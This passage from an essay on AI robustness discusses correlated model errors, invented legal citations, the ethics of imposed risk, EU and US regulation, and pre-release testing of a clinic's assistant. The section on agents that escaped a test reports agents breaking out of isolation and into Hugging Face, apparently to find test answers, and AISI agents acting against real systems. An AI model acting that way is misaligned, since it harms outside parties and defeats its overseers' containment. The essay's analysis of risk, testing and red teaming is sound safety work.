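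They also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. A tester asks both models about two statements of which exactly one is true, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false one, the tester can't distinguish them from two models that are right. Patients are also least likely to notice consistent mistakes.

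In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. If each model had been right 75% of the time and their errors had been unrelated, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. The leading commercial models are more accurate than most of these 15, but their errors may not be more varied. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more of their errors if they were individually accurate or came from the same developer.

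*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.77, whereas the paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters between 0.1 and 0.3. The size of the gap is uncertain because the human figure comes from other research that used different questions. Surprising events also raise the correlations by pushing everyone's errors in the same direction, but this happens with people too, and the gap is large enough that some of it is probably real.

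None of these studies followed actual job applicants. Employers who use the same model may give it different instructions, which would make its errors less uniform than in the table. Shared systems also have advantages. If the shared system wrongly rejects 1% of applicants instead of 10%, wrongful rejections fall from 1,000 to 100, though ten people still can't get an interview anywhere. The developer can also correct a mistake for every employer at once, if someone discovers it. An applicant turned down by ten employers rarely learns that one program made all ten decisions, so it helps a lot if employers have a person review some of the rejections.

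### What it costs to check plausible output

In 2023, lawyers for a man suing the airline Avianca in New York cited at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court and the other side questioned the decisions, the lawyers supplied copies, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's database of court decisions about material invented by AI. They also had to write to their client and to every judge whose name appeared on an invented decision.

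A single invented citation is a fairly mild failure, since anyone can look the case up and a court that catches the error can disregard it, but the harm falls largely on people who had no say in the matter. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) reports a warning from Linda Kevins, a New York judge, that these errors waste the time and money of the opposing party and the court, and may damage the reputations of the judges falsely named. Clients can suffer too, as when a federal judge barred a lawyer from representing the plaintiffs after finding fictitious citations in three of his filings, a case described in Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

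Someone who repeats an AI error may not have set out to use AI. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report about a senior crown prosecutor in England who cited a case that doesn't exist. The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search.

The number of known cases has grown quickly. Charlotin's database held about 712 decisions at the end of 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 1,455 by mid-May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill gives a total of 2,184 for 10 October. But *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (Henderson, 2026) reports that Charlotin has found a decrease this year, which he attributes to greater awareness and better models.

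A running total can't fall, so the rate of additions is more informative. The database grew by about 5.3 decisions a day from late December to mid-May and by about 5.0 a day from then until October. Growth slowed slightly during 2026, but both rates are well above the 2025 average of under two a day. Some additions may be older decisions that contributors found late. The count also leaves out invented citations that no court noticed. Pan and colleagues point out more generally that a count of incidents doesn't give a failure rate unless we know how much people used the system, and nobody knows how many court filings involve AI.

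Fake citations burden courts beyond the filings that contain them, because someone has to check the genuine citations as well. Suppose a court receives 1,000 filings a month with 20 citations each, and a clerk needs three minutes to check a citation. Checking them all takes 1,000 hours. If one filing in 100 contains an invented case, the clerk spends about 990 of those hours on filings that contain none. According to Bloomberg Government, judges have complained that the problem distracts them from the merits of the cases.

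Courts can shift this work to the people who file documents. The federal appeals court in Denver will require lawyers and people who represent themselves to certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation, Henderson reports. From the start of 2027, it can punish violations by striking out a document, dismissing an appeal or imposing a fine. This seems fair to lawyers, who should already be reading the cases they cite. It is harder on people without a lawyer, who are responsible for most of the British cases this year, according to the Guardian report. Specialised research tools don't remove the need to check. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which such tools gave false information in 17% to 33% of tests, though they have probably improved since.

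Governments face the same problem with reports they pay for. Pan and colleagues mention a Deloitte Australia report for the Australian government that cited nonexistent works and included an invented quotation from a court. An official who finds one such reference has to question whether the others are real.

Police have limited detective time to follow up tips. A tip line might get 50 genuine tips a month and have enough detectives to follow up 60. If AI agents add 200 plausible invented tips and the detectives pick 60 of the 250 at random, they will follow up only about 12 genuine ones. A filter that removes 95% of the invented tips and wrongly removes 10% of the genuine ones leaves 55 tips, which the detectives can handle. The police still lose five genuine tips a month, and the witnesses who sent them won't know their tips went unread.

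## Who owes robustness to whom, in ethics and in law

When a clinic launches an assistant or a company deploys an agent on the web, other people bear much of the risk. Some are customers, but others, like the witness whose tip goes unread, have never heard of the system. Whether anyone owes these people a more robust system depends on when it is acceptable to put others at risk.

### The argument from imposed risk

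Call a system fragile if it fails under changes that its makers should expect. One argument for a duty to make systems robust runs as follows:

1. Exposing people to a serious risk needs a justification that they could accept.
2. Releasing a fragile system exposes people to a serious risk.
3. Those who release it can reduce the risk at reasonable cost.
4. So they owe those people the reduction.

Unlike the argument for preventing misuse, this one covers every kind of failure. It also shows to whom the duty is owed. If the clinic skips a cheap fix and a patient has a stroke, the clinic has wronged her in particular, as well as making the world slightly worse.

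The conclusion doesn't follow yet, because people might accept a risk that could have been lower. Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, quotes a principle from the philosopher Yunmeng Cai that supplies the missing step. If a similar benefit is available at a lower risk, people can reasonably reject a rule that leaves the risk unchanged.

Most professional risk analysts would not accept premise 1. They weight each possible outcome by its probability and approve a risk if the total benefits exceed the total harms, whoever gets them. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, objects that this lets a benefit to one person offset a danger to another. For example, a factory's neighbours may breathe all of its pollution while the rest of the country gets most of the profit. Hansson starts instead from a right not to be exposed to risk by others.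 The right is prima facie, meaning that it holds unless something overrides it, and Hansson asks what can override it.

Hansson concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of "an equitable social system for risk-taking that works to her advantage". He reaches this rule by trying out simpler ones and repairing them. If a greater benefit to anyone could override the right not to be exposed to risk, the clinic could endanger patients to save on receptionists' wages. If only a greater benefit to the person at risk could override it, nobody could drive, because a pedestrian gains nothing from most of the cars that might hit her. She does gain from a system in which everyone may drive, so Hansson turns to whole systems of risk-taking. He requires the system to be equitable because one that leaves everybody better off can still be unfair. His example is a society in which one class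 does all the dangerous work and is only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

Fairness matters here for the patients whose way of writing the clinic never tested the assistant on. The assistant may still be better for them than no assistant, but they bear far more of its failures than other patients, and Hansson's final rule would count that against it. Hansson calls this rule preliminary, and it is hard to apply because somebody has to decide where the system begins and ends. If the system is the whole of modern medicine, almost everyone benefits from it, and the clinic could excuse nearly any assistant by citing antibiotics. Cai's principle rules out this excuse, since antibiotics would be just as beneficial if the assistant were safer.

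### Compensation for the person it happens to

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism gives premise 1 a different basis. It holds that an action is wrong if every set of principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People can object only on their own behalf, and the strongest individual objection decides the matter, which is why the football viewers' objections could not outweigh that of the man in the transmitter station.

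Contractualists disagree about how to treat risk. Endörfer's example is air travel, in a simplified world where the people under the flight paths never fly. Each of these ten million people has a one-in-a-million chance of a severe injury from falling debris, such as the loss of an arm, so about ten will be injured. According to *ex ante* contractualism, people discount the injury beforehand by its probability, so nobody has a strong objection and the planes may fly. According to *ex post* contractualism, the objection of whoever is injured counts in full, because somebody is practically certain to lose an arm, even if nobody knows yet who it will be. Losing an arm is worse than missing a holiday, so on this view the planes must stay on the ground.

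A popular assistant resembles this case. If it has ten million users and each faces a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal mistake, about ten people will die. The ex post view does not automatically forbid the assistant, though, because its users, unlike people who never fly, can benefit from it. If others would die without its advice, their objection to a ban is as strong as the objection that those ten people have to allowing it.

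Endörfer argues that it is hard to justify compensating victims on the ex ante view. Suppose $500,000 would fully make up for the lost arm. Before anyone knows who will be hit, a risk-neutral person would be equally happy with 50 cents in advance or a promise of $500,000 if hit. On the ex ante view, nobody could then reject a rule that paid everyone 50 cents and gave the man in the field nothing more. Endörfer finds this callous, and it's hard to disagree. Defenders can reply that most people are averse to risking a limb and would prefer the promise of compensation. Endörfer responds that a large enough advance payment would still persuade them to give up that promise.

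If Hansson is right, whoever releases a fragile system owes people both precautions and compensation for any harm that still occurs. But harm can be hard to trace, which limits compensation in practice, as another of his examples shows. Three chemicals each cause five extra cancers among 1,000 people. The first causes a cancer that almost nobody gets otherwise, so doctors can identify the victims. The second raises a cancer rate from 1.0% to 1.5%, so statisticians can detect the effect, but nobody can tell which patients the chemical made ill. The third raises a rate from 10.0% to 10.5%, an increase that is indistinguishable from chance.

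Strokes among patients who stopped their blood-pressure tablets on bad advice are probably more like the last two, since people with high blood pressure have strokes anyway. The clinic's logs record what the assistant told each patient, which is an advantage over a chemical factory, but they can't prove that the advice caused the stroke. Victims who can't show what harmed them will rarely get compensation, which makes precautions more important.

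### Benefits, disclaimers and delay

The most natural objection to premise 2 is that the people at risk also benefit. Suppose patients make a serious mistake with their medicines in 3 of every 10,000 cases without the assistant, and in 2 with it. The clinic has then reduced their risk, and it seems odd to accuse it of exposing them to one. But if a week's work would have lowered the figure to 1, the patients still have a complaint, because the relevant comparison is with the assistant they could have had, as Cai's principle implies. The objection also doesn't work for people who get nothing from the system, like the partner of the man who asked about her tablets.

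A developer or clinic may say that users agreed to the risk, because a notice under the chat window warns them that the assistant can make mistakes and tells them to check important information. This would answer premise 1, since people can accept a risk by consenting to it. Hansson shows that requiring everyone's consent would be unworkable, because anyone could then veto anyone else's driving, but that doesn't mean any consent is enough. Consent normally justifies a risk only if people understand roughly what they are agreeing to and have a decent alternative.

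The usual notice does badly on both counts. It doesn't tell the patient how often the assistant is wrong, or that it is wrong more often for people who write as she does. If the clinic has also cut its phone line, she has nowhere else to ask. And if she did check every answer about her medicines with a pharmacist, she would gain little by asking the assistant first.

Endörfer mentions Scanlon's view that a person's choice typically affects what we owe them only if it could have changed how likely they were to be harmed. This suggests a way to tell a useful warning from a useless one. "If you are thinking of stopping a prescribed medicine, ring this number first" gives the patient a way to avoid the harm when she needs it, whereas "AI can make mistakes" mostly helps the clinic defend itself afterwards. Even the useful warning doesn't excuse a defect that the clinic could easily have fixed.

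One objection to premise 3 is that precautions take time, and people who could have used the system suffer while they wait. Suppose the assistant would prevent four serious mistakes a month and cause one, and a fix for most of the errors it causes would take three months. Waiting for the fix would lead to nine more mistakes overall, so the clinic should launch now and install the fix when it is ready. If the assistant instead prevented one mistake a month and caused four, waiting would lead to nine fewer.

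The harm caused by delay is therefore a good reason to release some imperfect systems, but it does not excuse the developer from working on the fix. It is a weaker reason when nobody can repair the system later, as when a developer publishes the model's weights, or when the people who gain from an early release are not the ones who bear the risk. The clinic may also be able to avoid choosing between release and delay by letting the assistant answer questions about opening hours and leaflets now, and sending questions about doses to a pharmacist until the developer fixes the system.

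"Reasonable cost" is the vaguest phrase in the argument, and contractualism does little to clarify it. If only individual burdens count, a company with a million shareholders could have to spend a billion dollars to prevent one death, because each shareholder would lose only $1,000. The ex ante view avoids this by comparing the shareholder's loss with a tiny reduction in each user's risk. But it may then require too little, because a reduction that is tiny for each user can still save several lives. The argument establishes that cheap and effective precautions are owed, but leaves open whether expensive ones are.

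### A principle of its own, or part of preventing harm

In this argument, robustness matters because fragile systems hurt people, which suggests that it isn't a basic principle. The European expert group also tied robustness to the prevention of harm.

Systems that are robust but unjust provide the strongest support for the view that robustness is valuable only when what it preserves is worth preserving. Imagine a program that rejects nearly every benefit claim from a certain district, whatever the claimant's wording or evidence. Making its decisions more stable would make matters worse, since at present a lucky choice of words might still get a claimant her money. If robustness were valuable in itself, the program's stability would count in its favour, but it is hard to see how it does.

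The demand for robustness also rests on values other than preventing harm. Suppose two people in identical circumstances apply for a discretionary grant, and one gets it because the model happened to sample a different word. The other had no right to the money and may be no worse off than before, but she can reasonably complain that the office was unfair to treat like cases differently. Someone who plans a journey around an answer and then gets the opposite answer at the airport has a complaint about broken expectations. So the requirement of robustness seems to follow from several principles, of which preventing harm is usually the most important.

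A requirement can deserve its own place on a list even if it derives from another. Seat belts matter only because injuries do, but a law that told car makers to prevent injuries would be a poor substitute for one about seat belts. Similarly, someone told to make an AI assistant robust has to ask what happens when the questions change. If told only to prevent harm, they might watch the assistant for a week, see no harm and stop.

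The other common complaint is that principles like "AI should be robust" are too vague to guide anyone. The word alone is too vague, since two companies could both promise robustness while one tests against spelling mistakes and the other against organised attacks. Freiesleben and Grote's definition partly answers the complaint by showing that a robustness claim needs a target, a modifier, a domain and a tolerance. Someone can test, for example, a developer's promise of "at least 95% acceptable answers about blood thinners, whatever the dialect".

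Someone still has to specify the conditions under which a system must be robust, and a company that sets its own conditions can choose easy ones. The principle's vagueness is therefore mainly a problem of who has the authority to make it precise, and one purpose of law is to assign that authority.

### Dividing the work at the clinic

The premise about reasonable cost helps to divide responsibility, because different people can reduce different risks.

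| Failure | Developer | Clinic | Patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| The message about nan's thinners | Train and test on more dialects | Test with real patients' messages; send questions about blood thinners to a pharmacist | Name the medicine if the assistant asks |
| The supplement seller's page | Train the model to resist planted instructions | Limit the search tool to approved sites | Can do almost nothing |
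| The man who wants to drug his partner | Train the model to notice a stated or implied victim | Watch the logs and act on warnings | Is himself the wrongdoer; his partner can do nothing |

The developer should usually be responsible for weaknesses that every deployer shares. Suppose 1,000 clinics use a model, and the developer could train it to recognise regional names for common medicines for £500,000. Leaving the work to the clinics, at £2,000 each, would cost up to £2 million, and some wouldn't do it. The clinic should be responsible for whatever depends on local knowledge. Only the clinic knows that many of its patients write through a translation program, and it made the decision to connect the assistant to the web and the prescription software.

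The clinic also can't guard against a weakness that the developer has found but not disclosed, and the developer can't fix a failure that no clinic reports. A contract that makes the clinic responsible for everything changes who pays after an accident, but it doesn't enable the clinic to retrain the model.

Patients can be asked for honesty and a little attention, such as reading the warning that comes with an answer. Asking them to check answers as well is harder to justify, because a million users who each spend ten minutes ringing a pharmacist spend about 19 years between them on a weakness that somebody else might have fixed once. More can be asked of a pharmacist who uses the assistant at work, since she is trained to catch its mistakes and paid to do so.

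### What the EU's AI Act requires, and when

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes robustness a legal requirement for "high-risk" systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit and policing, as well as AI in some regulated products, such as medical devices. These systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and the Act suggests backups and fail-safe plans to achieve this. Systems that keep learning after release need measures against feedback loops, in which biased outputs become training data.

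The clinic's three failures would fall under different parts of the Act. Nan's message concerns robustness. The seller's page concerns cybersecurity, because Article 15 requires a system to resist outsiders who try to alter its outputs. The case of the man with the tablets comes under Article 9, on risk management, which covers reasonably foreseeable misuse.

If the clinic were in the EU, most of these duties might fall on it. The Act places them on the "provider" of a system, which is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and puts it into service under their own name. A clinic that builds an assistant on another company's model and offers it as its own is probably the provider of the assistant, while the AI company is the provider of the model. Whether the assistant is high-risk depends on its purpose. One that only gives opening hours is not, but one that advises individual patients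 on their medicines may well count as a medical device that needs outside assessment, which would make it high-risk.

As of December 2026, however, nobody has to comply with Article 15. The European Union has amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The rules for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

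| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private clinic that launched its assistant in July 2028 could therefore be exempt from Article 15 at first. Developers replace their models every few months, and a clinic that switched to a new one would struggle to argue that the design hadn't changed significantly, but the Act doesn't explicitly state whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

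The amending law cites late technical standards as one reason for the delay. These standards matter because the Act presumes that a system that meets them also meets the legal requirements. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that the EU has only gained time.

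### Robustness of what, and to what

Raposo argues that the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, while Tamponi and colleagues argue that Article 15's requirements aren't clear enough. The two criticisms are compatible, since a provider can face a heavy duty without knowing how to meet it.

Article 15 doesn't specify measures of robustness, thresholds or the changes a system must withstand. This was partly deliberate, because the Act sets general duties for every kind of AI and leaves the detail to standards. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that the planned standards will supply it. An international standard on neural networks that European bodies have adopted describes robustness as the ability to maintain performance under *any* circumstances, which no system can do. The standards in progress when they wrote were also mostly general, and largely didn't cover generative models.

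Like Freiesleben and Grote, they want the target and the changes stated, and they argue that both depend on the use, the data and the model. They compare two published studies of programs that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tested a kidney cancer program against six kinds of deliberate attack. In the other, they trained a tuberculosis program on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American ones. If a program passed one of these robustness tests, a hospital could infer almost nothing about how it would do on the other. The right measure of performance also varies. A video filter for children should let through very little that is harmful, even if it blocks some good videos, whereas a shop may accept false alarms from a system that spots most shoplifters.

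Their remedy combines general standards, which would set shared terms and principles, with standards for each field, such as healthcare. The field standards would list the changes that systems there are likely to encounter, the causes of those changes, and ways to guard against them. A public repository run by the standards bodies would link these risks to current tests, benchmarks and supervised trials, and companies could add new methods and report the results. Because the repository's advice would not be binding, the bodies could update it faster than a formal standard.

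This would help the clinic a lot, because it could look up what other providers of medical assistants test for. The main doubt is whether anyone can deliver it. Standards bodies that struggle to finish general documents would have to write many specific ones. Tamponi and colleagues want the list of changes for each field to be exhaustive, which may be possible for X-ray scanners but hardly for what patients might type. Companies that propose the tests have a reason to propose ones they pass, so somebody independent would need to choose among them.

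The Digital Omnibus shows that the EU can be more specific when the harm is narrow. Its recitals on fake intimate images list suitable safeguards, including refusal training, filters and abuse detection. Under these recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. "Sufficiently" is open to interpretation, but developers at least know which output to test for and that it matters whether the safeguards can be circumvented.

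### General-purpose models and the American states

The AI company that supplies the clinic has separate duties, which have applied since August 2025. Makers of general-purpose models must tell businesses that build on them what the models can and can't do. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations carries this risk. Makers of models with systemic risk must test them, including with adversarial attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models from theft and tampering.

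A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Developers who follow its safety and security chapter write down which risks they will accept and how they will test for them before release. The European Commission treats the Code as a practical counterpart to standards. However, European Parliament Research notes that only harmonised standards bring the presumption of compliance, and the Commission had not requested any for general-purpose models by October. Tamponi and colleagues say that neither the Code nor the Act defines robustness or explains how to assess it.

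Three American states have passed laws regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires published frameworks but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. A similar law in Illinois takes effect at the start of 2027 and will also require yearly independent audits starting in 2028.

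California's law makes each developer publicly fill in the details that the definition of robustness leaves open, then holds the developer to what it wrote. This partly answers the complaint about vagueness, but a developer can still write an undemanding framework, and an auditor who checks compliance with it may find little to object to. The law also concerns catastrophes, which it defines as single incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, so a patient who gets the wrong dose of ibuprofen has to rely on older law.

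### A chatbot's promise about fares

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how older law can deal with such a failure. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia heard the case of the bereaved customer whom the airline's chatbot had misinformed about discounts. Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot's reply had linked to the correct policy. It also argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that a remarkable submission.

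The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot. Air Canada had a duty to its customers to take reasonable care that the information was accurate, and it had not done so. The tribunal saw no reason why a customer should double-check one part of the website against another. It awarded about C$650 in damages, or C$812 with interest and fees.

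This is close to the moral argument. The deployer chose the system, profited from it and could have corrected it, while the customer had no way of knowing which of the system's statements to doubt. The decision has limited weight because this tribunal's rulings don't bind other courts. Air Canada offered no evidence about how the chatbot worked, so the tribunal didn't have to decide how much care a deployer must take with a system whose errors it can't fully predict. The case didn't really test disclaimers either, because the airline relied on its conditions of carriage but never gave the tribunal the relevant text. A clinic with a prominent warning beside each answer might do better in court, though probably not if it had known about the error for months.

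### Agents that escaped from a test

California's suit against OpenAI concerns people who had never used the system that harmed them. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that, according to the state, about 700 agents took part and the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face says that the agents were apparently looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test, and that they accessed five customer datasets.

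California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. It calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and says that OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face contacted the company. It also argues that businesses and the public should not have to pay to protect themselves from an AI company's experiments. No court has ruled on these allegations.

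The complaint follows the argument from imposed risk quite closely, except that OpenAI had not released these models. The second premise is therefore too narrow, because a developer can also expose strangers to serious risk by testing a system that can reach the internet. The lack of robustness here was mainly in the containment around the models. Hugging Face's customers had seen no disclaimer, and few of them stood to gain from the test.

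According to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. The company also says it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. The first point both helps and hurts OpenAI's case. If nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably, it is harder to say that OpenAI neglected a precaution it could reasonably have taken. But if every lab knew of the problem, the danger was foreseeable, and a company that can't contain an experiment can still make it smaller or postpone it.

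California relies on two general laws rather than its new frontier AI law. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the state says OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures. The other covers public nuisance, meaning interference with rights shared by a whole community. Florida had also sued OpenAI earlier in 2026, but over a released product. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* accuses the company of marketing ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks.

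The fines in the California case could be small. The state wants $2,500 from each of two defendants for every proven violation of the business-practices law. It says OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during tests but disclosed only 27 cases publicly. If a court counted 80 violations, the two defendants would owe $400,000 in total, though the amount could be far higher if the court counted each person misled. The state's other demands would probably matter more to OpenAI. It wants the company to give up any profits from the alleged violations, and it is seeking a court order that would change how OpenAI tests its models.

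## How robustness is tested before release

A court can order a company to test its models more carefully, but someone then has to decide what to test and which results are good enough. The clinic faces the same decisions before it launches its assistant.

Official guidance covers only parts of testing, so the clinic has to combine several sources and fill the gaps itself. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), introduces a draft about running benchmarks, which was open for comment until March 2026. NIST later released a draft of the TEVV-Athlon framework (for "test, evaluation, verification and validation"), which helps organisations build their own tests. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) gives 6 October as the closing date for comments on that draft. The clinic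 needs the TEVV-Athlon draft more, since nobody publishes a benchmark of its patients' questions. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July, but it leaves out red teaming, building new evaluations and interpreting results.

### Deciding what counts as passing

A reliability claim is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and documented evidence, as Pan and colleagues argue. The clinic should write down the first two before anyone sees a result. A hypothetical plan might look like this:

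| What must stay stable | Changes it must withstand | Condition for release |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers about medicines | Slang, misspelling, machine translation | At most 2 points below ordinary wording |
| Absence of dangerous answers | The same changes, plus tool faults | None in 3,000 questions |
| No prescription without approval | Tool faults, planted instructions | None sent in any test |
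| Refusal of harmful requests | Rewording | At least 95% refused |
| Help with harmless requests that look harmful | Rewording | At most 2% refused |

Failure needs a careful definition. Pan and colleagues count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the question to a person. The clinic can mostly agree, but it needs a limit on how often this happens. Pan and colleagues also count a correct answer as a failure if the reasoning behind it was unsound. This strict rule makes sense when an assistant takes the right dose from an out-of-date leaflet, because the next patient may ask about a dose that has changed.

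### Altered questions, repeated runs and broken tools

The clinic collects 3,000 questions from its phone and email records and makes three altered versions of each. Tamponi and colleagues note that testers can alter characters, words or sentences. Here that could mean adding typing errors, replacing "warfarin" with "thinners", and running the whole question through a translation program. A pharmacist checks a sample of the rewrites to make sure the right advice hasn't changed. The clinic also adds some edits that should change the advice.

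Rewrites only imitate how people write, so the clinic also needs real messages from patients who use a translation program. Suppose it has 300, and pharmacists normally accept about 95% of the assistant's answers. Chance alone could easily produce a gap of 2.6 points between the acceptance rates for these messages and the 3,000 ordinary ones, so the clinic would need about 540 to apply a tolerance of 2 points. Small groups of patients are therefore the hardest to protect by testing, although they often have the most to lose. Better statistics help a little. In its report AI 800-3, NIST analysed the results of 22 leading models on three benchmarks and found that generalised linear mixed models, which can account for each question's difficulty, often measure the uncertainty in scores more precisely than current methods.

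The clinic runs every version five times and compares the assistant's steps as well as its answers. If the assistant consults the drug database in only four of the five runs, it may still give the right dose every time, but it may have guessed in the run where it skipped the database. Rabanser and colleagues point out that agents are also harder to audit when their steps vary.

The next tests concern the agent's tools. Rabanser and colleagues made tools time out or return errors, and in separate tests they changed details such as the order of data fields and the format of dates. If the clinic's drug database doesn't respond, the assistant should tell the patient that it couldn't check. If an agent reads the date 05/06 as 6 May instead of 5 June, it may conclude that a patient is due for more tablets. The worst case is probably a lost confirmation. If the pharmacy software accepts a prescription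 but the agent never receives the confirmation, the agent submits it again and the patient gets two boxes.

A robustness score may not show how serious an agent's failures are. On Rabanser and colleagues' measure, an agent whose accuracy falls from 94% to 89.3% when tools fail scores 0.95. Someone has to read the extra failures to tell whether they are all harmless apologies or include double prescriptions.

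### Grading the answers

Four versions of 3,000 questions, run five times each, produce 60,000 answers. At two minutes per answer, a pharmacist would need 2,000 hours to grade them, which is more than a year's work. The clinic would instead have a language model grade everything. The pharmacist would read the answers the model marks as doubtful, plus a random sample of those it passes to find mistakes it missed.

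The clinic's severity scale might run from "no harm" through "inconvenience" and "needs treatment" to "danger to life". Rabanser and colleagues score each task by its most severe violation, and the clinic can do the same. A reply that gets both the opening hours and the dose wrong would then be scored only for the wrong dose. Two pharmacists should independently grade the answers that might be dangerous. If they often disagree, the clinic's definition of "dangerous" isn't clear enough to base a release decision on.

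### Red teaming and safeguards

Rabanser and colleagues deliberately left out attacks, so the clinic also needs a red team. It could include a pharmacist who knows which advice would do the most harm, a security tester who plants instructions in web pages, and a program that generates attacks. The team should have several days and be free to build on attacks that nearly work. The clinic should record how many attempts each successful attack took, because a safeguard that fails after ten minutes is much weaker than one that holds for a week.

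Red teaming an agent can be dangerous. In a test of hacking ability, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents internet access, as a real attacker would have, and in a few runs they acted against real people and systems. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Before resuming, it tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they run, and reassessed their design. To avoid similar harm, the clinic should attack a copy of its system, with invented patients and a pretend pharmacy. A copy is safer but less realistic. The real pharmacy software might accept a duplicate order that the pretend one rejects, so the clinic has to check such details separately.

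To test the safeguards against misuse, the clinic needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that resemble them, such as questions from people who hide tablets in the food of a relative with dementia. Suppose it writes 300 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones.

| Filter setting | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 297 of 300 (99%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) |
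| Moderate | 291 of 300 (97%) | 15 of 1,000 (1.5%) |

The clinic would choose the strict setting if it tested only the harmful set. When it adds the harmless set, the strict setting fails the condition on harmless requests and the moderate one passes. The result depends on how closely the harmless requests resemble the harmful ones, since almost any filter will allow a question about opening hours. Repeating each request also matters, as in Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1.

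The clinic has to test the product that patients will use, with its filters connected. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in one of its safeguard classifiers. Testing a classifier by itself can't reveal that a system has stopped using it. One simple precaution is to send a few known harmful requests through the live system every day and raise an alarm if any gets an answer.

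### Watching the assistant after launch

Testing continues after release because the evidence goes out of date. Pan and colleagues say that test results apply only to the exact configuration tested, and that a change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow calls for new tests of whatever it affects. The clinic should therefore repeat most of its evaluation if the developer replaces the underlying model, but a correction to the opening hours needs only a few test questions.

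The clinic can start with a small group of patients and have a pharmacist read some of the replies. Suppose the assistant sends 200 replies a week, 1% of them are bad, and the pharmacist reads 30. She will need ten weeks to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad reply. Random reading is too slow for dangerous errors, so she should also read every reply that mentions a blood thinner or a changed dose. Patients need an easy way to report problems, and the clinic should log the total number of conversations so it can calculate the complaint rate.

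Before release, the organization releasing the assistant should decide under what conditions it will switch the assistant off. Otherwise the people who launched it will have to decide when something has gone wrong and patients already rely on it.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose the assistant gets through all 3,000 questions, asked once each, without a dangerous answer. If its true rate of dangerous answers is p, and the trials are independent, the probability of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ, where n is the number of trials. The largest p that would still produce a clean test at least 5% of the time satisfies

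(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. With 3,000 clean trials it is 0.1%.

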